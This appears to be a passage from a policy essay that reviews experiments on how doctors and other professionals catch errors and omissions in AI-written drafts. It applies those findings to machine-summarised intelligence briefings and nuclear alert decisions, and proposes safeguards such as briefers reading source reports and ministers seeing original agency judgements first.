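In an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues showed 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated reply to review and edit. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the serious errors in four of the replies. One reply misspelt the name of a medicine, another gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed the signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal complication of diabetes.

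The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested whether 20 doctors would correct the errors in four AI-generated drafts. Each error was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. On average, doctors missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts.

Between 35 and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. An office that treats edits as proof of a careful review would be wrong about those drafts.

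Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, although more than a fifth were faulty.

Doctors seem to be choosier in live clinics. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes hospital pilots in which staff used 12 to 36% of the machine's drafts. In one pilot, staff sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also found that drafts in live pilots nearly always needed editing. But these pilots mostly measured how often staff used the drafts, how long they took and what they thought of them, so they don't show how many errors reached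 patients. A doctor who dislikes a draft can also write the reply from scratch, which an aide with five minutes left may not have time to do.

Editing a draft doesn't always save time either. In one of the pilots, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading messages and no less time replying. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may need longer to edit such drafts than to write their own replies.

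### False statements and omissions

Two of the four planted errors, the blood clot and the child's diabetes, were omissions. The doctors caught a quarter to a third of both omissions and other errors, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* points out, whereas machine checkers did worse on omissions. This seems to contradict the argument that editors find omissions harder to spot, but the experiment had only two drafts of each kind, and the symptoms were in the patient's message, next to the draft. A dissent left out of a briefing draft may be at the end of a long document that the editor hasn't opened.

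Three more evaluations support the earlier finding that omissions outnumber false statements in medical drafts. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), researchers in Seoul audited 50 drafts from a small model. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 study of summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* reports the results of *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, in which 31 doctors rated notes by an AI scribe, a program that writes up a consultation from a recording.

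| Drafts | With an omission | With a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 50 emergency department discharge notes | 6 | 1 |
| 100 clinical summaries | 25 | 2 |
| 356 clinic notes | 18% | 11.5% |

If people missed two-thirds of both kinds of error, as in the experiment with patient messages, 100 summaries like those in the second row would go out with about 17 omissions and one false statement. The omissions would usually matter less. In *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) cite research in which 44% of invented sentences but only 16.7% of omissions were rated serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

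Counts of omissions also depend on how strict the counting is, since it is easier to agree that a statement is false than that a missing one mattered. In one published audit of five AI scribes, omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. *One note in three* (2026), which examined three scribes, found a far smaller share after a panel reviewed each suspected error. The panel upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions.

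Song and colleagues also tracked an error that the model, not the researchers, had introduced. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six emergency doctors who edited the draft removed the error, and the least experienced doctor left it in.

That result is much better than the one in the experiment with patient messages, and the doctors took a median of only 32 seconds per note. But it concerns a single error, and each doctor had written a discharge note for the same patient at least an hour earlier. An editor who has just written up a case is more likely to notice an invented splint than an aide seeing the report for the first time.

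The researchers looked for the six omitted items in the notes that the doctors had written without the model. In 21 of those 36 notes (58%), the doctor had left out the same item. Song and colleagues infer that the items were not critical for safety. That may be right for these patients, but the white paper on Iraq left out the Air Force's dissent, which shows that experienced people can also omit something important. In the audit, the researchers did not check whether the doctors restored the missing items when they edited the drafts.

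### Where the figure of 7.8% comes from

The strongest evidence for human review is a figure quoted by O'Kane and colleagues, who write that review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These percentages are shares of notes that contained at least one such error, not shares of errors. They come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), a study of 217 notes that doctors at two American health care organisations dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software produced the drafts, so the errors were mostly mishearings, such as "grown mass" for "groin mass".

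Two people checked each note in turn, first a professional transcriptionist and then the doctor who signed it:

| Stage | Notes with a significant error | Significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Software's draft | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor's signature | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The number of significant errors fell by 91% at the transcriptionists' stage, and the remaining number fell by about half at the doctors' stage.

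A transcriptionist's whole job is to correct the text against the recording. The recordings averaged just under six minutes, and the corrected text came back a median of 61 minutes after the doctor finished dictating. The doctors then took a median of 23 hours to sign the note, but this includes waiting time, and the study didn't measure how long they spent reading.

Checking a draft against a recording is also an unusually good way to catch omissions, because someone who listens from beginning to end hears every word the draft lacks. Even so, missing words survived slightly more often than added ones. After both reviews, the signed notes still had 4.7% as many missing words as the software's drafts and 3.7% as many added words.

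The doctors' part looks more like approving a briefing draft. When transcriptionists can't understand a passage, they mark it with question marks and a blank, which the doctor is supposed to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes (7.4%) still contained these marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. Some doctors had evidently signed without reading the note, or had seen the blank and left it. People approving a machine draft could miss or ignore a warning in the same way.

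The study may slightly understate the errors that remained after correction, because the students who prepared the reference transcripts used the transcriptionists' versions as a guide and may have repeated some of their mistakes. A reduction of this size is still good evidence that people can correct machine text when they have the source, the time and no other task. The equivalent in a briefing office would be a trained checker who reads every source report in full alongside the draft. There may not be time for that in a crisis.

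### Editors stay close to the draft

In *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (2022), which predates today's models, Lai and colleagues ran an experiment with 72 people that compared editing a machine's summary with writing one from scratch, using news articles and Reddit posts. Editing helped when people knew little about the subject, but not when the machine's summary contained inaccurate information. This is a problem for crisis staff, because people who know little about a subject are also the least likely to notice inaccuracies.

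Models have improved since then, and in the Seoul experiment the machine's drafts were better than the doctors' own notes. Three other emergency doctors rated all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which:

| | Completeness | Correctness | Conciseness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's own note | 4.03 | 4.20 | 4.11 | 3.85 |
| Machine's draft | 4.34 | 4.45 | 3.98 | 4.16 |
| Draft after editing | 4.23 | 4.38 | 4.23 | 4.17 |

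Editing made the drafts more concise, but slightly less complete and less correct. This may be partly an artefact of the raters seeing each unedited draft six times. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, the edited notes were more concise and otherwise about the same as the drafts. The raters also agreed only weakly about correctness. Neither analysis showed that the doctors' edits made the notes more accurate on average, even though five of the six doctors had removed the invented splint.

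The edited notes stayed close to the machine's wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, their overlap with the draft was 0.83, compared with 0.69 for the notes the same doctors had written without it. Five of the six doctors followed this pattern. Keeping most of the wording was sensible here because the raters preferred the drafts to the doctors' own notes, but people may stay just as close to a bad draft.

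Drafts can also make different people's texts more alike. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which six cancer specialists answered 100 hypothetical patient messages. Their replies became more consistent when they had machine drafts, about 7% of which posed a risk of severe harm or death. Any false agreement that arises when several ministries use the same model may therefore remain after editing.

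The largest measured effect comes from a radiology experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories for how suspicious an image looks, a task similar to choosing a word on the American likelihood scale. With each image, the radiologists saw a category that they believed an AI product had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

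| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns overstates the harm that wrong suggestions did compared with working alone, because correct suggestions probably helped. Experience reduced the effect considerably but did not remove it. Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

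A writing assistant can also change what its user thinks. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant set up to argue for one side. It influenced the opinions they expressed in their texts and in a survey afterwards. An analyst who works on a draft that leans towards the exercise explanation might come to share that view, and would then see less to correct. Professional analysts may be harder to sway about their own subject than the public is about social media, but the experiment didn't test that.

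### The consultants' experiment

The consultants discussed earlier in connection with misplaced trust chose how to use GPT-4, so they weren't correcting a finished draft. Their results still matter here because they were professionals doing a task that looked like their normal work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who circulated the study as a working paper in 2023, deliberately chose a task that the model handled badly.

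Lijo, citing the version published in 2026, reports that consultants with the model were faster but 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The 19 points are an average over the two groups that had the model. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who had it were 25% faster.

According to the working paper, the consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The spreadsheet seemed sufficient, but details in the interviews changed the answer. Similarly, a sentence about cloud cover in an intelligence report can change how much weight a vehicle count deserves.

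Two groups used the model, and the one that had received a short introduction to using it was less accurate. Training people to write good instructions for a model may therefore do little to help them judge its answers, and could make them more confident in it.

### From the clinic to the operations centre

No published trial appears to have given intelligence or military staff a flawed machine draft to correct. The West Point cadets, who did better than the public at resisting wrong advice, were identifying aircraft. Applying the medical results to a crisis staff therefore means comparing the conditions:

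| Condition | In the experiments | In a crisis staff | Likely effect on escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Mostly professionals in their own field | Analysts know the subject, but the aide who edits the official's page may not | Fewer at the analyst's desk, more at the aide's |
| Reviewers | Usually one | Several in a row | Fewer, if each one really checks |
| Sources | Usually available to the reviewer | Sometimes closed to the reviewer | More |
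| Fatigue | Ordinary working sessions | Night shifts, perhaps for weeks | Probably more |
| Rank | No superior had approved the draft | A senior officer may already have approved it | Probably more |

Access to the sources is probably the most important difference. The transcriptionists succeeded because they had the recording. An aide without clearance for the source report can judge only whether the draft is plausible, and fluent drafts usually seem plausible. "Moved to launch positions" would sound reasonable to an aide who couldn't see that the report gave no destination.

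The main advantage of a crisis staff is that it has several reviewers. For a planted error that 13 of the 20 doctors missed, the chance that one doctor picked at random would have missed it is 65%. The chance that three doctors picked at random, each checking the draft alone, would all have missed it is about 25% (13/20 × 12/19 × 11/18).

In a briefing chain, however, the second reviewer sees a text that the first has approved, and may check it less carefully for that reason. Rank could add to this effect, since a junior officer may hesitate to change a sentence that a general has accepted. The experiments described here didn't vary rank, so any estimate of its effect on draft correction relies on judgement.

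The earlier experiment on high stakes gives little reason to rely on a crisis making people more careful. It still could, because the doctors in the simulation knew that no real patient would receive their replies, whereas a staff officer knows that a minister will read the page.

### Ways to organise the review

One remedy is to have someone who hasn't seen the draft read the source report, write down the points the minister needs, and only then compare them with the draft. The Seoul data give a rough idea of how well this might catch omissions. When a draft had left something out, 15 of the 36 notes that doctors had written without the model (42%) contained it. At that rate, one reader would catch an omission 42% of the time, and two would catch it about 66% of the time (1 − 0.58²), if they worked independently and the chance were the same for every item. Nearly everyone probably leaves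 out certain items, so the real gain from a second reader would be smaller.

The error marking in the dictated notes also supports using independent readers. Two people marked a sample of 33 notes and found 329 errors, but both caught only 171 of them. If the rest were split evenly, each reader found about 250, so adding the other reader raised the total by almost a third. Most of the errors that only one reader noticed were minor changes to ordinary words.

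In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), AI systems looked for 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, so if a machine is the second reader of a draft, the human reader's time would be best spent on what the draft leaves out.

Writing an independent summary takes time. The doctors in Seoul needed a median of about 70 seconds to write a note and 32 seconds to edit a draft, so doing both would take longer than writing alone. A staff could reserve independent summaries for the two or three reports that most affect the decision.

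An editor can write down a judgement before opening the machine-written draft. Fogliato and colleagues tested the effect of answering first in *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

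For a briefing, the editor could summarize the source report in one line, such as "preparation unlikely, evidence thin, one agency disagrees", and then look for those three points in the draft. Using the line as a checklist should make the editor less tempted to defend it. The experiment tested decisions about X-ray images, so the effect on text has yet to be measured.

The evidence for labelling machine-written text is much weaker. The doctors who let two-thirds of the faulty replies through knew they were reviewing AI-generated drafts, and they still didn't check them properly. Hu and colleagues describe a survey experiment in which 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee were slightly less satisfied with a reply when they learned that AI had helped to write it. This shows that a label can affect a reader's opinion, but not that it helps anyone find an error. Labelling individual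 sentences could be more useful in a document that mixes human and machine writing, but editors might then skip the unlabelled sentences, including any that a colleague had copied from an earlier machine summary.

The remaining possibility is to plant errors in the drafts. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. Clinicians surveyed in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they verified 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had come across errors checked more. The last result fits the idea that seeing errors keeps people careful, although careful people may simply notice more errors.

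Planting errors isn't enough on its own, though. In the experiment with patient messages, four of the 18 drafts contained planted errors, and most of the doctors still missed them. It would also be important to tell editors straight away when they miss an error, but the medical studies described here didn't test whether such feedback improves the next review.

Even without that benefit, planted errors would let an office estimate how many real ones escape:

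> Real errors that escaped ≈ real errors corrected × (planted errors missed ÷ planted errors caught)

Suppose an editor catches 10 of 30 planted errors over a month and corrects five real ones. The editor has probably missed about ten real errors. This estimate assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find, and it is very rough because the numbers are so small.

A planted error that the editor misses could reach the minister, so an office should use this method only in exercises, or with software that holds back each draft until it has restored the original text. The planted errors should include deleted dissents and missing caveats as well as wrong statements, because editors who get feedback only on wrong statements will learn to look only for those.

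## How the wording of a briefing changes a decision

An error that gets past the editor does harm only if it changes what the official does. A small distortion can change a close decision, but even a large one may have no effect when the decision isn't close.

Suppose a minister has to decide whether to raise the alert level of the country's forces because of the missile units in the invented report. Let p be the probability that the other state is preparing an attack, C the cost of a needless alert, and L the cost of failing to act on a real threat. Raising the alert costs C if there is no threat, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Holding costs L if there is a threat, so its expected cost is p × L. The minister should raise the alert when holding would cost more, which works out as:

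> p > C ÷ (C + L)

With C = 1 and L = 1.5, the threshold is 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%. These numbers and the probabilities that follow are invented.

A minister reads the whole report, including the exercise announced in May, estimates a 30% chance that the missile units are preparing for use, and leaves the alert level unchanged. A second minister gets a shorter version: "Two missile units have left garrison and may be preparing for use." Unaware of the exercise, this minister estimates a 60% chance and raises the alert level.

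A summary can also prevent an alert that the evidence justifies. Suppose the sky clears on Wednesday and new images show crews loading equipment. All the agencies now judge preparation "likely (55 to 80%)", though they see no sign of an imminent launch. A minister who reads this puts the chance of preparation at 65% and raises the alert. If the minister instead reads a summary that keeps only the reassuring part, "There is no sign of an imminent launch", he or she might put the chance at 30% and leave the alert level unchanged.

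| What the minister reads | Estimate from the full report | Minister's estimate | Choice | Expected cost | Cost of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, full report | 30% | 30% | Hold | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Tuesday, without the exercise | 30% | 60% | Raise | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Wednesday, full report | 65% | 65% | Raise | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Wednesday, without the judgement | 65% | 30% | Hold | 0.98 | 0.35 |

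Many distortions don't change the decision. If a minister orders an alert only when the estimate is above 40%, a shift from 5 to 25% makes no difference. But the American definition of "unlikely" covers 20 to 45%, which includes the threshold, so the minister can't decide from that word alone, even if the summary preserves it. The 40% rule also assumes that an alert removes the threat and doesn't affect the other state's plans. The second assumption is doubtful in a nuclear crisis.

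### People who read the summary and not the source

In the financial experiments described earlier, the readers whose decisions changed were language models. Tests with human readers are rarer, and most of them are about shopping.

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports the largest effect, found by the group that measured how often summaries change the tone of their sources. Seventy people read either original product reviews or machine summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The university calls this "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of 62%.

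The researchers had picked summaries with extreme changes of tone, so the result shows how much a badly slanted summary can sway readers. An average summary has a much smaller effect. In the same project, 26.5% of summaries changed the sentiment of the review. Even if each of those moved readers by 32 points and the others had no effect, the average shift would be about 8 points.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading order matters. They asked 278 Americans to consider buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants rated each product after reading the seller's description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers edited Amazon's AI summaries by hand to make a favourable and an unfavourable version of each.

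On average, the summary moved people's attitude to the product by 0.64 points in its own direction, on a five-point scale. About half of the ratings didn't move at all. The coefficients of the researchers' statistical model give these average shifts for a reader whose earlier rating was typical:

| When people read the summary | Favourable summary | Unfavourable summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reviews | 0.30 | 1.48 |
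| After the reviews | 0.16 | 0.62 |

The unfavourable summaries may have had a larger effect partly because of the study's design. People had just read the seller's description, so they probably started with a good opinion, which could fall further than it could rise. The effect of order is harder to attribute to the design. A summary had more than twice as much influence when people read it first, whereas the reviews had about the same influence in either position.

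When the summary and the reviews agreed, neither moved people significantly more than the other. When they conflicted, the reviews moved ratings about twice as far as the summary did. A source report can therefore still correct the first impression a minister gets from a distorted summary. The minister has to read the report, though, and Wang and colleagues cite research in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click on the links below it.

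Participants also consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, although the summaries sometimes influenced them more. An official who believes that summaries are only a starting point may therefore be wrong about their effect.

### Framing, confidence and probability words

Framing experiments describe the same choice in different words, such as lives saved or lives lost. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), students chose between a safe option and a gamble, and could first open cards with more information. When they opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 19 percentage points more often if it was worded in terms of gains. When they opened more cards, there was no clear difference.

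The students chose how many cards to open, so those who opened more may have been less affected by framing because they were more careful to begin with, not because they read more. Each topic also appeared with only one wording, so differences between topics could account for part of the gap.

Even with the cards, the models in the same study had a gap of 10 points or less between the two wordings in only 6 of 18 comparisons, and two models still had gaps of 28 to 66 points. Staff who ask a model to recommend an option, not just summarise reports, should test it with both wordings.

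In another experiment, reported in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), people given a statement worded to favour a position were initially more supportive of it on two topics, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. Framing had no significant effect on how they later changed their opinions on any topic. The initial difference can still last, because two groups that start apart and shift by the same amount remain just as far apart.

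Readers can interpret the same probability word very differently. In 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that produced it, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording. With the threshold of 40%, only some of them would have raised the alert. The American scale with its percentages was meant to prevent this confusion, but it helps only if the minister's page includes the percentages along with the words.

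*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which people adjusted their reliance on AI to how confident it sounded. This helps when the confidence is justified, but it makes a rewrite that strengthens a judgement more dangerous. Expressing some uncertainty can also increase trust. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites work in which a medium level of expressed uncertainty had this effect, so a summary that hedges in the wrong places might seem more credible than one that doesn't hedge at all.

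The West Point experiment on aircraft identification was more encouraging. Before each piece of advice, Kahn and colleagues told participants either that its source had undergone extensive testing or that testing was still going on. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for the well-tested source (8.5% against 4.6%), while comparable members of the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both (11.7% against 11.4%). The paper's summary statistics give higher switching rates overall, so the ratio is safer to use than the levels. The result suggests that people with some training can use a short statement about a system's record, though the statement tested here described the source rather than hedging the advice itself.

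### Officers and senior officials

No published experiment appears to have compared decisions that officials or officers made from a language model's summary with those a comparison group made from the source reports. In the closest studies, the officials or officers could see that they were dealing with an AI system.

In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel worked with a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants tended to distrust the system's recommendations, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced this distrust and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges on what shapes their trust in AI for strategic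 decisions, but the survey measured trust in a described system, not decisions made with one.

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how analysts should present "AI-enriched intelligence" to the most senior readers, those who make national security decisions. The term covers anything derived wholly or partly from machine learning, including language models. The study was carried out for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and commissioned by GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for ministers.

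Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers reviewed the literature and spoke to 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials in interviews and focus groups. They also ran a tabletop exercise on election security with 16 senior officials. The officials received assessments based on the results of a fictional classifier, a program that sorts material into categories.

The officials questioned these results much more than they normally question other intelligence. They wanted confirmation from sources that a person could interpret, and they trusted AI more to detect an event than to explain its cause. They would have used the results to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for high-stakes action. One participant who knew little about AI "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". Participants with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left the others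 out of parts of it.

The officials knew that researchers were watching, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed their behaviour. For a briefing office, it matters more that the officials knew they were looking at AI results. A classifier's output comes with a label and an error rate, but a machine-written summary looks like any other staff paper. The exercise therefore shows that senior people can be sceptical about AI results they recognise, but not how they respond to a summary they don't know is machine-written.

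The study's six recommendations also fit classifiers better than summaries. The right-hand column applies them to the short version of the invented report that lost the exercise:

| Recommendation | What it could do about the lost exercise |
|---|---|
| Standard wording for the limits of AI-enriched intelligence, and guidance on when to tell readers about it | Warn the minister, if the guidance treats summarising as a use worth mentioning |
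| A plain assessment for everyone, with technical detail on request | Help if the detail includes the source report and not just data on the system's performance |
| A review of analysts' training needs, followed by training | Teach analysts to look for omissions |
| Basic training on AI for decision-makers and their staff | Prompt someone to ask what is missing |
| Short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings | Explain the system's usual weaknesses, though the expert may not have read this report |
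| A formal accreditation programme for AI systems | Keep out a model that often drops caveats, if the tests look for omissions |

Hughes and colleagues also describe how an analyst could simplify the technical information about a system by reducing many measures to two, accuracy and consistency, and then to a single rating of statistical confidence. That rating would inform the usual words for likelihood and confidence. This keeps the page readable, but it is deliberate uncertainty absorption. A minister can't tell from one rating whether the system tends to miss real events or to raise false alarms, and those faults have opposite implications for an alert.

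Most of the people consulted thought a final product would usually need only a statement that AI was used, because the analyst remains responsible for judging the system's limits. That is reasonable when the analyst has checked the result, but it does not cover a summary that the minister's own staff produce after the analyst has finished.

### Alerts, letters and other steps short of launch

On the night of 24 October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Nixon about enforcing a ceasefire. He said the Soviet Union would have to consider acting alone if the United States would not act jointly. Within hours, American officials raised the alert level of their forces around the world, including nuclear forces. They also had intelligence about Soviet troops, but the letter was central to the decision. Soviet leaders did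 not respond with an alert of their own.

The American officials had the letter itself. A summary such as "Moscow will intervene" would have left out both the condition and the word "consider". The documented case shows that a few sentences can contribute to a nuclear alert within one evening, and that the other side doesn't always escalate in response.

Other steps short of launch also depend on written assessments, and each has its own threshold. With invented costs, a few of them might look like this:

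| Decision | C | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the other capital | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Order more reconnaissance | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Raise the alert level | 1 | 1.5 | 40% |
| Move bombers to other airfields | 3 | 2 | 60% |

Steps that could calm a crisis tend to be easy to take and have low thresholds, while steps that look threatening have higher ones. An error in a summary is therefore unsafe in either direction. If the summary wrongly lowers the estimate from 30% to 5%, decision-makers cancel the phone call and the reconnaissance, and if it wrongly raises the estimate to 65%, they add the alert and the bombers.

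In a hypothetical case, a state bars AI from every formal nuclear function (warning, planning, consultation and the transmission of orders). Its conventional intelligence service still uses a model to condense reports on troop movements, and the minister's staff use those summaries to write the daily briefing page. The page doesn't mention that the movements are part of an exercise, and the minister raises the alert level.

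The other state's satellites detect the change. Suppose its analysts had put the chance of an attack at 5%, and think an alert is five times as likely before an attack as at other times. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack rise from 1:19 to 5:19, which raises their estimate to about 21%. The state then puts its own forces on alert.

Analysts in the first state still see a 30% chance that the other side is preparing an attack. If they consider the other side's alert three times as likely from a state that is preparing an attack as from one that isn't, their estimate rises to 56%, well above the minister's threshold. Their own state's alert, which began with a missing sentence, now seems justified by new evidence.

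The factor of three is too high, because a state that would answer any alert with one of its own reveals little about its original plans by doing so. The right factor is close to 1, so the estimate should stay near 30%. An analyst who knows that the first state moved first can work this out, but a minister who reads only "Enemy forces have gone on alert" probably can't.

People would have made every decision in this scenario. It would not break the public promises that cover only the use of nuclear weapons, and it might not break the broader American promise either, since a staff member had approved the page. Keeping AI out of nuclear command doesn't prevent this kind of influence, because the AI-written text entered the briefing before anyone thought of the subject as nuclear.

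The likelihood of the later steps is a matter of judgement. The Soviet reaction in 1973 is evidence against an automatic spiral. But Gordievsky's account of Moscow's false alert message in November 1983 suggests that a nervous intelligence service can misread even ordinary activity. A minister who expects a strong reaction should treat a needless alert as more harmful. If C rises from 1 to 2 and L stays at 1.5, the threshold rises from 40% to 57%.

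### Why an official might not be misled

Senior officials have usually read thousands of staff papers and know that they leave things out. They question their briefers, call colleagues who have other sources, and discount papers from an office that always expects the worst. The officials the Turing Institute studied asked for corroboration from both open and secret sources, though no experimenter had instructed them about automation bias. The Israeli results also support this view. On this view, how shoppers choose a dog leash is a poor guide to how a cabinet decides, and one bad page will rarely change a serious decision.

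This is a strong objection to any claim that a distorted summary leads straight to an alert. It is weaker as a reason to tolerate distorted summaries, because several of these checks can depend on the summary they are supposed to test:

| Check | Independent of the summary | Not independent |
|---|---|---|
| Question the briefer | The briefer has read the source report | The briefer has read only the summary |
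| Compare papers from two offices | Each office worked from its own evidence | Both condensed the same report |
| Ask an allied government | The ally has its own satellites or agents | The ally received the same report |
| Ask a specialist | The specialist sees the original wording | The specialist comments on the minister's page |

A minister who asks "How sure are they?" may get a confident answer from a briefer who is only repeating the written briefing. The minister can check by asking what the briefer has read, but people in a hurry often forget to ask.

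Suppose the minister instead cuts every alarming estimate by a quarter. The mistaken 60% becomes 45%, which is still above the threshold. A sound estimate of 50% becomes 37.5%, so the minister holds when an alert would be right. The minister still doesn't know about the exercise the briefing left out, and a general discount weakens accurate warnings as much as false ones. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after, in their account, its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification.

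An official who wants to discount only machine-written papers has to recognise them. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) tested 69 readers, most of whom said they knew language models well. They could not reliably tell human-written abstracts of research papers from ones a model had written or edited, though they were confident in their guesses. They rated human abstracts edited by the model more favourably than purely human or purely machine-written ones. The model was small, and the readers were judging quality rather than making decisions, but a minister has even less time to study the style of a page.

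The checks are most valuable when at least one goes back to the source. Suppose three independent checks each have a 50% chance of exposing the missing exercise. All three will miss it 12.5% of the time. If two of them instead rely on the same summary and can't expose the omission, it will go unnoticed 50% of the time. An official who has made three checks will probably feel equally reassured in both cases.

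### Rules for the briefing room

An office could require whoever briefs the minister to have read the source reports. The minister's questions would then be a real check, because the briefer could explain that the exercise was announced in May and that one agency disagrees. The rule takes none of the minister's time. The briefer would need about 20 minutes to read twelve 400-word reports at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, and much longer for longer assessments. The briefer would also need permission to see the reports. An office that can't spare 20 minutes could apply the rule only to the two or three reports on which the decision depends.

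The briefer could answer two standard questions about each of those reports: what is the most plausible harmless explanation, and who disagrees with the main judgement? The first answer would have restored the mention of the exercise, and the second the mention of the dissent. At half a minute per answer, answering both questions for all three reports would take three minutes.

A second rule is to attach the agencies' original judgements to the page. The invented report has 43 words, so twelve like it would total 516 words, about one page, and take a little over two minutes to read. There would be little reason to summarise them. If each report's key judgements ran to 150 words, the minister would need seven and a half minutes to read all twelve. That may be too long in a meeting, but the minister could read them on the way there.

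In the experiment with shoppers, a summary had less influence on people who had already read the reviews. This suggests that a briefing should put the agencies' original words first and the machine's summary below them. Putting the originals in an annex is safer than leaving them out, but the minister may not open it and would still see the summary first. The shoppers' result needs to be tested with real briefings before anyone treats it as settled, but an office would lose little by adopting this order in the meantime.

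The strictest rule would ban generated prose from nuclear consultations. This would make almost no difference in the minutes after a missile warning, because staff write hardly any prose then. In a crisis lasting days, staff would have to write the text they now edit. The emergency doctors in Seoul took a little over twice as long to write a note as to edit a draft. If the same ratio applied to a briefing page, half an hour of editing would become about 66 minutes of writing. Copying the agencies' key judgements word for word would avoid most of that delay.

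A ban that applies only when text reaches the consultation would also come too late for text that a model had condensed two offices earlier. To enforce the ban, staff would need a record of how each paragraph was produced, which goes further than the Turing Institute's advice that not every use of AI needs a label. A tired officer's summary can also leave out the exercise, so the ban is worthwhile only if the people who write in the model's place have read the sources.

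The rule would also have to cover translations. If a letter from the other leader arrives at night in a foreign language, a machine can translate it in seconds, while a human translator might need half an hour to translate it carefully. The staff could use the machine translation to decide whom to wake, and have the human translation ready alongside the original before anyone proposes an alert.
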